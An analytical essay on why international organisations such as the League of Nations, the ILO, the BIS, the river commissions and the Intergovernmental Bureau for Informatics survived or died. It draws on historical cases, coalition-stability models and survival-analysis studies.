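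The Assembly unanimously approved Germany's admission, its permanent seat and the three extra elected seats on 8 September 1926. Some delegates disliked voting on these measures together. Fridtjof Nansen of Norway wondered whether the procedure broke the Covenant, and the Dutch delegate recalled that his country had opposed the increase from four elected seats to six in 1922 because it expected further demands. The number did rise again, to ten in 1933 and eleven in 1936.

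The League gave states Council seats to satisfy their claims to status, but each new seat made unanimity harder and the Council less able to act. The Council had eight members in 1920 and fourteen after Germany joined. If each member independently has a one-in-twenty chance of objecting to a proposal, eight members will all agree about 66 per cent of the time, and fourteen about 49 per cent.

Some fight over rank was probably unavoidable once Germany demanded a permanent seat. The Covenant made it worse by setting no test for permanent membership. A state that failed a published test, such as a minimum share of the budget, could hope to pass it later. Brazil had no test to pass, so a refusal amounted to a judgement that it was not important enough. The United Nations avoided repeated contests of this kind by fixing its permanent seats in the Charter. However, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal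 (2001) point out in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* that Japan and Germany still have modest roles there because they cannot reverse a decision made in 1944–45.

### When outsiders build their own

Brazil left the League without setting up an alternative. But a state outside a technical body often still needs what that body provides, and may look for it elsewhere.

In October 1919 the Allied governments signed an air navigation convention in Paris. It created an International Commission for Air Navigation, under the League's direction, to set common rules for aircraft and pilots. Members could give aircraft from non-member states only special, temporary permission to fly over their territory. The voting formula gave the five leading Allied powers just enough votes to outvote all other members combined. Countries that had been neutral in the war objected to both rules.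 The members agreed in 1922 and 1923 to allow separate deals with non-members and give each state one vote. These changes took effect in 1926, and several neutrals then joined.

The United States had signed the Paris convention but never ratified it, partly because its commission was tied to the League. In February 1928 the United States and other American states signed their own convention on commercial aviation in Havana. It created no standing commission and no common technical standards, but it left Europe and much of the Americas working under different rules. The split ended when governments met in Chicago in 1944 and wrote a new convention, which required its members to withdraw from both older ones. The International Civil Aviation Organization opened under the new convention in 1947 and took over the international regulation of civil aviation.

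In public health, the League built a rival to an existing body, the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, which had opened in Paris in 1909 to share information about epidemics and oversee the quarantine treaties. The League's founders hoped to absorb such bodies, but Article 24 of its Covenant required the consent of the states that had created them. The United States, a member of the Paris office, refused. The League therefore set up its own Health Organisation, and in 1923 the two bodies reached a compromise under which the committee running the Paris office also advised the League's organisation. They worked side by side, with some duplication, until the World Health Organization took over from both after the Second World War.

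Neither split did great harm, because airlines can cope with two rulebooks and two offices can both count cholera cases. Rival bodies would do much more damage in arms control, where a state could choose whichever had the weaker limits. In both cases, the older and newer bodies stayed separate until governments replaced them after a world war, when the United States was ready to join a universal organisation and help pay for it.

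### Start small or start broad?

Koremenos and colleagues argue that the right membership depends on the problem an institution faces. They expect states to restrict membership when cheating is tempting, because any extra member might cheat, and punishing one that does may force the others to suspend their own co-operation. They also expect restriction when states are unsure of one another's intentions. A demanding entry requirement helps in that case, because a government that plans to break the rules is less likely to meet it. The World Trade Organization, for instance, makes applicants change their trade laws before they join. When the main dispute is over how to share the gains, they expect wider membership, because more members make more bargains possible.

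They call these claims conjectures and accept that they can conflict. They also note that excluded states may evade or undermine the rules. The League faced a severe enforcement problem and deep uncertainty about what Germany wanted, and both favoured a small, selective membership. But no organisation for keeping the peace in Europe could withstand Germany or Russia evading or undermining its rules.

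The League's entry requirement also applied to too few states, and only when they joined. Japan and Italy, which defied the League in the 1930s, were original members and had never had to show their good intentions. Germany gave guarantees in 1926, and its government at the time may well have meant them, but Hitler's government did not consider itself bound by them.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that an organisation can achieve deeper co-operation if it starts with the states most committed to it and admits others as their preferences move closer. Suppose seven states are negotiating how strict a set of rules should be, and on a scale of ten they prefer levels of 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all seven join at once and decide by majority, they settle on the middle preference, 4. If the three keenest states start alone, they settle on 8 and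 can require later members to accept it.

The founders' higher level lasts only if the voting rules protect it. If a simple majority can change the level, the four states that join later can lower it from 8 back to 4. If a change needs six of the seven votes, they cannot. But after a broad start, the six-vote rule would keep the level low, because any two reluctant states could block an increase. Strict voting rules preserve whatever the first members agreed, so they suit a small, ambitious group much better than a large, cautious one.

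If many states join at the start and help to write the rules, they have less reason to call those rules illegitimate or to set up a rival body. The drawback, which *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes, is a choice between broad membership and deep commitments. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change so that the American president could join without the Senate, and the United States later left anyway. Large numbers also slow negotiations. The GATT's first members took eight months in 1947 to agree a 26 per cent tariff cut, while the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to reach 38 per cent. Part of the difference must be due to harder subjects, since the later round also covered services and farming.

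Cihon and colleagues suggest that a critical mass of states could move first on parts of a problem, such as testing standards for autonomous weapons, instead of waiting for a comprehensive treaty. This is sensible where outsiders can do little harm in the meantime. But if one outsider alone can defeat the purpose, the group's rules will not bind the state whose participation matters most.

The League of Nations had the weaknesses of both broad and narrow membership. With more than forty founding members and a unanimity rule, it was too broad for deep commitments. It also lacked the United States, Germany and Soviet Russia, whose absence mattered more than the number of states that had joined.

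### Why a small group may stay small

Starting small and growing later works only if outsiders eventually want to join. A model associated with the economist Scott Barrett explains why they may not. It comes from work on environmental treaties, where everyone benefits from cleaner air whether or not they help pay for it. Barrett called such treaties "self-enforcing" because no outside authority can impose them, so countries must find them worth joining and staying in.

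Suppose there are ten identical states, and each can pay 1 to give every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A state acting alone would lose 0.7, so it does nothing. States that sign an agreement do whatever is best for the members as a group. In a group of k members, each payment brings the group 0.3k. Paying is worthwhile only if 0.3k is more than 1, so the group needs at least four members.

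| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | – |

Four of the ten states form a stable group. If one leaves, the other three stop contributing, and the state that left gains nothing instead of 0.2. A fifth state will not join, because it gets 1.2 outside and would get only 0.5 inside. If all ten contributed, each would gain 2, but any of them could leave and get 2.7 while the other nine kept contributing. The stable group produces a total gain of 8 for the ten states, out of a possible 20.

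A larger benefit makes the group smaller. If each payment gives every state 0.6, two members are enough to make paying worthwhile, and a third prefers to stay out. Total gains rise only to 10, while the possible total rises to 50. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, show that in this version of the model the stable group size is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up to a whole number.

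#### Which assumptions matter?

Whether a state stays in an agreement depends largely on what it expects to happen after it leaves. In the basic model, the remaining members carry on if they still benefit, and the leaver assumes that nobody will follow it out. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the alternatives in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*. Some economists assume that any departure destroys the whole agreement. Under that assumption, all ten states stay in, because each would lose 2 by leaving.

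A more realistic version assumes that states consider whether others would leave after them. In the ten-state example, a group of eight is then stable. Each member gets 1.4, but if one left, others would follow until only four remained, and the first to leave would get 1.2. With the larger benefit of 0.6, all ten stay in for the same reason. The gloomy result that agreements stay small when they matter most therefore depends heavily on the assumption that governments are short-sighted.

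The size of a stable group also depends on costs. Karp and Simon show that stable groups can be any size once the model drops the common assumption that the cost of each further step rises at a steady or increasing rate. The example also treats states as identical, which real states are not. Grabisch and colleagues report that when countries differ, large groups can form, but mainly among countries that contribute little to the common good. A large group may therefore achieve little more than a small one.

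Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also modeled states that meet repeatedly and punish cheats only in ways they would not later want to renegotiate, and still found that agreements could do little. Adding a second agreement alongside the first does not solve the problem either when there are many states, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*.

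#### Penalties and members-only benefits

A state that joins the group pays 1 and gains an extra 0.3, so it ends up 0.7 worse off than if it had stayed outside while the members paid. A trade penalty of more than 0.7 on outsiders removes the advantage of staying out, so all ten states join. A members-only benefit worth more than 0.7, such as shared technology or market access, has the same effect.

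A trade penalty is weak when few states impose it. If an outsider loses 0.12 for each member that restricts trade with it, four members can impose a penalty of only 0.48, which is too small to bring in a fifth. Six members can impose 0.72, which is enough to bring in a seventh and then the rest. Under the same rules, an agreement can therefore stay at four members or grow to ten, depending on whether the founders can gather six at the start. This calculation does not include the members' own losses from the penalty, which for Britain in 1935 were most of its exports to Italy.

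Two other devices look attractive but have drawbacks. An agreement can require all ten states to ratify before it takes effect, so that each knows its refusal would leave everyone with nothing. But if one refused, the other nine would gain by going ahead without it, and the reluctant state may expect them to. The other device is a charge for leaving, which Grabisch and colleagues find can produce a larger stable group. In the ten-state example, a charge above 0.7 would keep members in, but it would not persuade a fifth state to join a group of four, and might make that state more hesitant.

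The air convention of 1919 reserved for its members the valuable right to fly over one another's territory. Some neutral states stayed out until the rule was relaxed, and the United States helped write another convention. In the model, an outsider can only join or go without the benefit, but in practice a large country can often form its own club with other countries.

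## Why did other bodies from the same years survive?

The League's Council and Assembly broke down in the 1930s, but most international bodies got through the depression and the war. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, counts 62 intergovernmental organisations in 1939, of which 45 survived to 1949. The survivors differed widely in their money, members and tasks, but most of those examined here shared the advantage of still being useful to a state or group of officials with real influence after the war.

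| Body | Daily work | Main income | Members | 1939–46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | Labour standards, statistics, advice to governments | Government dues, mostly through the League's budget | Governments, with delegates from employers and unions | Moved to Montreal |
| Bank for International Settlements | Deposits and payments for central banks | Banking profits | Central banks | Stayed in Basel, but its board stopped meeting |
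| Drug-control boards | Trade figures and estimates of medical need | The League's budget | Independent experts, who monitored nearly all countries | Opened offices in Washington |
| International Bureau of Education | School surveys and an annual conference | Small government contributions, later also stamp sales | 15 governments in 1939 | Stayed in Geneva and sent books to prisoners of war |

### The labour organisation that found a new sponsor

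The International Labour Organization (ILO) began in 1919 under the same peace treaty as the League. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the ILO's conference. Each delegate has one vote and can use it against their own government. The conference adopts conventions on matters such as working hours, and these bind only the governments that ratify them.

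The ILO had a better membership than the League. It admitted Germany in 1919, seven years before the League did. Manley Hudson recorded that the United States became its fifty-ninth member on 20 August 1934. *The International Labour Organization* (Maul 2019) explains that President Roosevelt's officials wanted information for their own social reforms and hoped that international standards would stop foreign competitors from undercutting American firms that had to pay for those reforms. The ILO's conference made entry easier by resolving that membership "shall not involve any obligation under the Covenant" of the League.

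In the 1930s, Germany and Italy withdrew from the ILO as well as the League. The Soviet Union joined the ILO in 1934, but it rarely attended and ratified none of its conventions.

After France fell in June 1940, territory under Axis control surrounded Switzerland, and the Swiss government came to see the international bodies in Geneva as a political burden. The ILO's American director, John Winant, asked the US government to host the organization. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, refused because hosting the ILO could look like taking sides in the war. Canada then offered rooms at McGill University in Montreal. About 40 staff travelled there through Lisbon, and the ILO laid off most of the others.

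While based in Montreal, the ILO kept sending advisers to Latin America. In October 1941 it brought more than 100 delegates from 35 countries to New York to discuss reconstruction, and in 1944 its conference in Philadelphia adopted a declaration of economic and social aims for the postwar world. It became a specialised agency of the United Nations in 1946, despite Soviet hostility. It returned to Geneva in 1948, according to ICAO, the civil aviation agency that also settled in Montreal.

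Maul calls Roosevelt's election probably the most important single reason for the ILO's survival. This judgement is more persuasive because the ILO supported and co-published the book, which might have been expected to give more credit to the organisation's own merits. But the ILO had also put itself in a position to benefit from the election. Its officials had kept an office in Washington since 1920 and had met Roosevelt in 1930, when he was still governor of New York.

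### A bank, two drug boards and an education bureau

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) opened in 1930 to handle the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. It lost this main task in 1931, when the payments stopped. It continued to take deposits from central banks and invest them, and its regular meetings gave central bankers a private place to talk.

The conduct of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) during the Nazi years nearly led to its closure. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied Prague, the BIS carried out an order to move about 23 tonnes of Czechoslovak gold into the German central bank's account. During the war it accepted interest payments from Germany in gold, some of it looted. In July 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, where governments designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, passed a Norwegian proposal to close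 the BIS as soon as possible.

Nobody carried out the Bretton Woods resolution to close the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The resolution set no date, and the governments at Bretton Woods could not close the bank themselves. Closing it required a three-quarters majority at the bank's general meeting, where central banks held the votes, and several European central banks wanted to keep it. American enthusiasm for closing it faded after 1945. The BIS gave back looted gold in 1948, and by then western European governments were using the bank to settle payments among themselves.

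The drug-control boards had a more technical job. Under a 1925 convention, the Permanent Central Opium Board collected figures on narcotic production, stocks and trade. A 1931 convention required each government to estimate a year ahead how much morphine, cocaine and similar drugs its country would need for medicine and science. Another small board, the Drug Supervisory Body, examined these estimates. It also wrote estimates for countries that sent none, even if they had not signed the convention. When a country's imports exceeded its estimate, the Opium Board notified the exporting countries, which then had to stop shipments for the rest of the year.

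American delegates had walked out of the talks that produced the 1925 convention, but the United States ratified the 1931 convention. Early in 1941, it let both boards open offices in Washington, less than a year after turning the ILO away. Hospitals needed more morphine in wartime, and governments still wanted to know where the supplies were. The United Nations took over the system in 1946, and the International Narcotics Control Board replaced both boards in 1968.

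The International Bureau of Education began in 1925 as a private institute in Geneva, and governments began joining in 1929. It collected information about school reforms and, from 1934, held an annual conference on education. The war made the conference impossible, so the staff instead sent more than 600,000 books to prisoners of war and helped set up "internment universities" in the camps. In 1940, when money ran short, the bureau began issuing postage stamps to pay for the work.

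Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes the bureau's survival partly to its neutral, factual work and partly to its large and varied membership. The point about neutrality is convincing, but the one about size is not. The bureau had 15 members in 1939, while in her data the organisations that survived the next decade averaged 23 members and those that closed averaged 20. It probably helped more that the bureau was cheap to run and depended little on government money.

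After the war the bureau worked closely with UNESCO and in 1969 became part of it, which Debre and Dijkstra count as integration. The bureau had always claimed to stand above politics, but Hofstetter and Schneuwly (2024), in *The International Bureau of Education (1925–1968)*, find that the Cold War clearly affected it in its last years of independence. In 1963 newly independent African states demanded that the annual conference exclude Portugal because of its colonial policy. The bureau's directors replied that other organisations could deal with that.

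### Two rivers

The Rhine and Danube commissions make a useful comparison because both existed to keep a major European river open to ships of different countries. The Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine dates from the peace settlement of 1815, and the European Commission of the Danube from the settlement of 1856.

The Danube commission had the stronger formal powers of the two. It could charge tolls, borrow from private lenders and issue binding rules without asking its members first. These powers got it through financial trouble. In 1866, when a war between Austria and Prussia had brought it close to bankruptcy, it raised money by selling bonds backed by its tolls. It borrowed again in the 1930s, when the depression cut river traffic.

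The Danube commission's income and powers did not help it when the states along the river turned against it. The peace treaty of 1919 gave seats on the commission only to Britain, France, Italy and Romania. (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes a wider membership, which matches a separate commission for the upper Danube.) In November 1936 Germany renounced the treaty rules on its rivers, which it said the victors had dictated. Two years later Britain and France agreed to hand most of the commission's powers to Romania, which controlled the river's mouth. In August 1940 Germany declared the commission dissolved.

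Germany rejected the Rhine commission in the same announcement of 1936. It resumed work after the war because the Western Allies controlled the river and wanted it open, and it still operates. On the Danube, the Soviet Union now controlled the votes of every riverside state but one. At a conference in Belgrade in 1948, it refused to restore the old commission and pushed through a new convention without the Western powers. The commissions for the Elbe and the Oder, which also flowed largely through the Soviet sphere, never met again.

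If the border between East and West had been drawn elsewhere, the Danube commission might be the one that survived. Its founders could hardly have planned for that. They might have lowered the risk by giving the states along the river a larger stake in the commission, since a body run largely by distant powers had few supporters once those powers lost their influence.

### A computing body that closed

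The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI) is the closest of these cases to AI, and it should have been fairly safe because it did technical work in peacetime and had a large staff. Of the 150 organisations that Debre and Dijkstra studied, only four with more than 50 staff died. Three of them, the League, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon (the Soviet bloc's economic organisation), ended after a major upheaval in world politics. The IBI was the fourth, and Debre and Dijkstra call it the "odd one out" because it ended without such an upheaval.

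The centre was a sensible idea, but it opened too late. *UNESCO and Informatics* (2005) recalls that around 1950, well-informed people thought the world might need only a handful of computers, which then filled whole rooms. An international centre would let countries share one. UNESCO members adopted a convention to create the centre in 1951, but finding enough governments willing to join took ten years. Pohle (2016), in *Information for All?*, reports that the centre was established in Rome in 1961 and began operating in 1964. *Communications of the ACM* says it opened in January 1962 and attributes the delay to a lack of money. By then the United States, Britain and other rich countries had their own computing centres and did not need a shared one.

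The centre's role changed between 1969 and 1974. Under its new name, it advised governments on how to use computers and how the technology might affect their societies. This attracted developing countries, and membership rose to more than 40. The organisation's own description of its work, *The Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI)* (1985), lists training seminars, pilot projects, expert missions and a bibliographic database. These services were useful, but other organisations could also provide them.

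The new work was also more political. A 1978 IBI and UNESCO conference in Spain declared that "any nation that wishes to remain sovereign must achieve independence in informatics," according to *Electronic Publishing and Information Flows*. The IBI's director, Fermín Bernasconi, then called for a "New International Informatics Order" to reduce the dominance of Western companies. Only 12 countries signed the declaration meant to start it. The United States, home to most of those companies, would deal with the IBI only through UNESCO.

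France, Italy and Spain were the IBI's only industrialised members, and together they paid nearly 90 per cent of its budget. In 1984 UNESCO began preparing its own informatics programme, which it launched in 1986. Governments had to pay separate dues to the IBI, but UNESCO's regular budget covered the new programme. Pohle, who worked from the archives of both organisations, shows that UNESCO officials expected this to draw members away from the IBI. France gave notice of withdrawal in 1984, the same year a French scientist became chair of the committee preparing the UNESCO programme. Spain and Italy followed and gave large sums to the new programme. Some of the IBI's poorer members had also stopped paying.

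If members who pay a share s of a budget leave, the others must pay 1/(1 − s) times as much to keep it the same. UNESCO lost about 30 per cent of its budget when the United States, Britain and Singapore left in the mid-1980s, so its remaining members would have had to pay about 1.4 times as much. The IBI's remaining members, which were among the poorest countries in the world, would have had to pay nine or ten times as much. The IBI's members voted in 1987 to dissolve it, and it closed the following year with 108 employees and debts of $20 million. UNESCO took over some of its work but refused the staff and the debts.

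Debre and Dijkstra attribute the closure to rapid change in the field and competition from UNESCO. Both mattered, but technological change alone did not close the IBI, which had already continued for nearly two decades after its first purpose became obsolete. Its new services left it vulnerable because the countries that most wanted them could not pay, while those with the money had an alternative.

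### Which features explain survival?

An organisation is better protected if its members need its service even in a crisis and cannot easily meet that need in another way. The drug boards fit this explanation well. Ships needed a navigable Danube throughout the war and afterwards, but the states that held its banks could manage the river without the old commission. The Bureau of Education fits less neatly, since its main service stopped in 1939 and it survived by inventing a different one.

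Independent income helped the BIS, which did not have to ask hostile governments for money. Tolls twice kept the Danube commission from bankruptcy but could not protect it from Germany or the Soviet Union. The ILO survived without comparable income. Earning money therefore protects a body against members who will not pay, but does little against a state that controls the territory where it works.

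Several survivors also had support from people outside foreign ministries whose own work depended on the organisation. Central bankers did the most, because they held the votes that could have closed the BIS. The ILO's unions were less decisive. The Nazi government crushed Germany's unions within months of taking power in 1933, and the workers' delegates in Geneva could not keep Germany in the ILO. The main American union federation distrusted the ILO throughout the 1920s, and it was Roosevelt's administration that brought the United States in. Computer scientists never gave the IBI comparable support. They had formed their own international federation after a UNESCO congress in 1959, and it worked closely with UNESCO.

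Low political stakes are harder to judge, because they can change. The ILO survived even though it dealt with strikes, working hours and forced labour, and despite disputes at its conferences every year from 1923 to 1935 over whether Fascist Italy's worker delegates represented any workers. The International Copyright Organization, which opened in 1952 with 14 members on four continents, looked much safer. But developing countries wanted cheaper access to foreign textbooks, which rich countries mostly published, and by 1971 the dispute had ended it. Like computing, copyright became political once poorer countries noticed who was benefiting from the existing rules.

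Having a powerful sponsor explains more of these outcomes than any feature of design. The United States supported the ILO and the drug boards, the Western Allies controlled the Rhine, and European central banks supported the BIS. The Danube commission and the IBI lost the support of the states that mattered to them. A weakness of this explanation is that the right sponsor is easy to identify in hindsight. In 1930, an observer would not have expected the United States to rescue the ILO.

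### Did they last because they avoided the hard problem?

The other bodies survived largely because none of them had to stop a great power from doing something it badly wanted to do. Several failed or backed away when they came near a task of that kind. In 1927–28 the ILO tried to draft a convention on the freedom to form unions, which would have condemned Mussolini's government, but gave up when even the democracies could not agree on it. Its 1934 convention on unemployment benefits had two ratifications by the outbreak of war. When the collapse of an Austrian bank in 1931 set off a financial crisis across central Europe, the BIS organised a loan that was far too small to contain it. These failures did not destroy either body, because members could still use the rest of what it offered. The League's Council had nothing similar to fall back on after it failed to stop Italy's conquest of Ethiopia.

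But an easy task did not guarantee survival. The IBI closed even though it never had to restrain an aggressor. A body with a dangerous subject can also last, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has, though it too does not restrict its strongest members' weapons.

The drug boards came closest to doing something difficult. They set yearly limits for each country, applied them even to countries that had not agreed to them, and could have a country's supplies cut off. Legal manufacture fell towards the amount needed for medicine. The great powers accepted these strict rules partly because their own hospitals would still get all the morphine they needed, and the losses fell on drug manufacturers and traffickers. The boards could do very little about the opium trade in Japanese-occupied China, where Japan, itself a great power, was making money from it.

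## Which features go with long life across many organisations?

Powerful sponsors saved several of the bodies that outlived the League, but a few case histories cannot show how typical that was. Some researchers have therefore compared hundreds of organisations. Their clearest findings are that technical bodies and those with large staffs last longer. They disagree about the effects of membership size and external shocks, and none can show that a particular design feature caused an organisation to survive.

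### How survival analysis works

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations and found that 218 had ended by 2015, after an average of 23 years. A new organisation's expected lifespan is much longer, because that average leaves out the 343 still running.

Survival analysis deals with this by counting each organisation as a survivor for as long as researchers can observe it. For each age, researchers divide the number of organisations that ended by the number still running at that age, which gives the hazard, or the risk of ending in a given year. An organisation still running when the data stop leaves the calculation then and does not count as having ended. Debre and Dijkstra used this method on 150 organisations and found a median life of about 65 years.

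Small differences in yearly risk add up to large differences in survival. Suppose 2 per cent of organisations with small staffs end each year. About 55 per cent would remain after 30 years. If organisations with large staffs have a hazard ratio of 0.11, their yearly risk is 0.11 times as high, or 0.22 per cent, and about 94 per cent would remain.

### How many organisations have died?

The answer depends on whether researchers count an organisation as dead when its work continued elsewhere. Of the 218 endings Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted (216 in her later article), 61 involved a successor and 40 a merger or absorption. Members dissolved 58, and 48 faded away, which she defines as ten years without activity. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) rechecked the records of 534 organisations and counted 140 deaths, or 26 per cent rather than 39 per cent.

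Some of these decisions require judgement. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats the League of Nations and the International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952, as cases of replacement, because the United Nations and its refugee agency took over much of their work. Dijkstra and Debre count both as deaths.

### Are the early years the most dangerous?

The risk of an organisation ending is highest in its first two or three decades, so surviving the first five years is not much reassurance. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 47 of the 218 endings came within ten years of founding and about 64 more in the following ten. That is about 8 per cent of all organisations in their first decade and about 12 per cent of the rest in their second. The risk later falls and levels off at around 50 years, or at around 40 according to Debre and Dijkstra.

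Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that organisations become more likely to survive as their staff gain expertise and governments adapt laws and routines to them. The first body in a field may also set standards that later ones have to follow. The International Telecommunication Union, for instance, eventually took over the work of several younger telecommunications bodies.

Organisations' average risk of ending each year would fall with age even if none of them became safer. Suppose half of all new organisations are frail, with a 10 per cent risk each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After 20 years most of the frail ones have gone and the average is about 2.2 per cent, but each surviving frail organisation still has a 10 per cent risk.

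Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later article compares death rates in calm and turbulent periods. She identified the turbulent periods mainly from changes in the relative power of major states, and added the Great Depression and African decolonisation.

| Period | All bodies, per decade | Non-technical | Technical | Under ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–23 | 35% | 46% | 11% | 35% |
| 1929–38 | 22% | 24% | 29% | 26% |
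| 1939–49 | 27% | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| 1956–67 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| 1968–78 | 8% | 12% | 6% | 15% |
| 1979–88 | 6% | 7% | 4% | 5% |
| 1989–98 | 18% | 18% | 9% | 10% |

She concludes that young organisations are especially vulnerable in turbulent times. The years 1939–49 strongly support this, since young organisations died at twice the overall rate. The other turbulent periods do not support it, since young organisations did no worse than average around the First World War and better than average after the Cold War. A new organisation is probably fragile in a crisis as severe as the Second World War, but the evidence for a general rule is thin.

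### Technical work

In the 2018 data, technical bodies, which mainly do research, measurement or standard-setting, have a hazard ratio of about 0.60 compared with economic organisations. The ratio falls to 0.47 if replacement by a successor counts as survival, because technical bodies often end by passing their work to another organisation. Security organisations do much worse on this second measure, with a ratio of about 1.8. Members usually have no reason to replace a military alliance that has lost its purpose, but they still need technical work such as maintaining common weights and measures.

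Technical organisations also survived the First World War and its aftermath more often than economic ones. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, two of the 19 technical ones failed, compared with six of the ten economic ones.

Technical work gave no visible protection in the 1930s, when the death rate was 29 per cent for technical bodies and 24 per cent for others. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that the technical bodies ran out of money during the Depression, but does not test this. The table gives an overall rate of 22 per cent, which must be inconsistent with the other two because an overall rate has to lie between the rates for the two groups. The "all bodies" column is a rate per decade, while the others seem to cover whole periods. That explains some mismatches elsewhere in the table but not this one, because 1929–38 is exactly ten years. Since at least one of the three figures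 is wrong, the gap between 24 and 29 per cent is too small to mean much.

The advantage also disappeared in 1956–67. Several of the technical bodies that closed then had brought colonial powers and their former colonies together to work on subjects such as statistics and farming. Newly independent governments may have seen these bodies as tools of foreign influence, even though their work was routine.

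### Do more members, a broader mandate or stronger central powers help?

Organisations with more members usually last longer in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Each additional member is associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of ending, and ten more with about a 27 per cent lower risk. In 1968–78, the organisations that ended had 8 members on average, while the survivors had 28. During the Second World War and its aftermath, the averages differed by only three members.

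Debre and Dijkstra find no significant effect of membership size on death. They count members every year, whereas the 2018 article counts them at the end of an organisation's life or in 2015. Organisations gain members when they succeed and lose them when they fail, so a late count will make a large membership seem to prolong life even if it doesn't. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns of a similar problem. Debre and Dijkstra also account for staff size and have far fewer deaths in their data, so they could easily miss a moderate effect. A larger membership probably helps a little, if only because a body with three members ends by definition when one leaves.

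In the raw data, 41 per cent of regional organisations ended, compared with 28 per cent of global ones. The model's estimate for European organisations is much more extreme, at about seven times the risk of global ones. But in the same model, organisations that restrict membership by region have a much lower risk than those open to all states. Almost every European organisation restricts its membership in this way, so the two estimates largely cancel out and should be interpreted together.

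The evidence on broad mandates is mixed. A broad organisation can drop one task and take up another. Debre and Dijkstra find that single-purpose bodies become relatively more vulnerable as they age. But in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's detailed comparison of 1939–49 and 1968–78, the organisations that survived and those that died worked on almost the same number of policy areas.

She also scored each organisation from 0 to 3 on whether it could settle disputes, monitor members and enforce rules. In 1939–49, the organisations that ended scored slightly higher than the survivors (0.6 against 0.4). In 1968–78, they scored slightly lower. The abstract lists weak central structures as a risk, but she concludes in the main text that neither central powers nor broad scope made organisations significantly less likely to end in these periods.

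### Staff, flexibility and voting rules

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether an organisation's design helps it survive. They drew a random sample that reflected the mix of regions and subjects, and added a few prominent bodies such as the United Nations if the draw had missed them. By 2014, 89 of the 150 organisations were still running, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had become part of another organisation. The last group was too small to analyse.

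The next table converts the results of their full model for 1945–2014 into hazard ratios. The brackets give the 95 per cent margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors. A range that includes 1 is consistent with no effect.

| Feature | Death | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 permanent staff | 0.11 (0.02–0.59) | 2.6 (0.5–13) |
| Stronger formal institutions | 0.75 (0.24–2.3) | 0.19 (0.04–0.86) |
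| More flexible rules | 1.1 (0.4–3.4) | 1.5 (0.3–6.2) |
| Wider differences in members' preferences | 0.74 (0.23–2.4) | 5.9 (1.3–26) |

Staff size is the strongest predictor of survival. The published coefficient is −2.22, which gives the ratio of 0.11. Over the whole period since 1815, the coefficient is −1.46 and the ratio is about 0.23. The true effect could be much smaller than either estimate, because only four large organisations in the sample died.

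Debre and Dijkstra think a large staff can help members reach compromises, and can also find new work for the organisation and resist attempts to close it. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, for example, the agency lobbied other governments to pay more. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, which many people had thought obsolete, helped give it a new role after the 2008 financial crisis.

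Replacement follows a different pattern. It is more likely when members disagree more, which Debre and Dijkstra measure using members' votes in the UN General Assembly. It is less likely when governments have invested in strong formal institutions, such as procedures for settling disputes. Members who cannot agree on how to reform an organisation may find it easier to start again, unless the old one would be too hard to replace. A large staff does not clearly make replacement less likely, perhaps because officials can often move to the new body.

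#### Rules for changing the rules

Founders often include clauses that let members withdraw, amend the treaty or review it after a fixed period, so that the organisation can adapt. Debre and Dijkstra expected these clauses to extend an organisation's life but found no effect. This is weaker evidence against flexibility than it sounds, because only about a quarter of treaties lack such clauses, which leaves a small comparison group. The margin of error is also wide enough to allow a substantial effect in either direction.

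A vague mandate might help an organisation survive more than a formal amendment clause does. Organisations with vague mandates had roughly a third of the risk of dying of other organisations, though this result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Officials with a vague mandate can take on new work without asking governments to ratify a new treaty.

Majority voting has an effect that changes with age. In one of the models, the hazard ratio compared with consensus voting at age t, in years, is

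e^(4.96 − 1.93 ln t)

This gives a ratio of about 6 at five years, 1 at thirteen years and 0.2 at thirty years. Majority voting goes with a higher risk at first and a lower one later. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that stable voting coalitions take time to form and then help an organisation avoid deadlock. Outvoted members might also leave or lose interest early, so that only groups with similar aims remain.

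Both explanations are plausible, but there are few cases. Twelve of the sixty organisations that allowed majority votes died, after about 15 years on average. For the first year, the formula gives a ratio of more than 140, which is too high to take literally. The broad pattern may be right, but the exact age at which the risk changes is uncertain.

### Do external shocks kill organisations?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks wars and economic crises are a leading reason organisations die, while Debre and Dijkstra find no significant effect of war, falling national income or changes in the balance of power. They partly measure different things. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni asks whether more organisations die during worldwide upheavals, whereas Debre and Dijkstra ask whether an organisation is more likely to die when its own members fight each other or become poorer.

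A world war can weaken an organisation even if none of its members fight each other, because delegates cannot travel and governments cut its funding. Most of Debre and Dijkstra's models also start in 1945 and so leave out the two periods with the highest death rates, though a model that goes back to 1815 gives a similar result.

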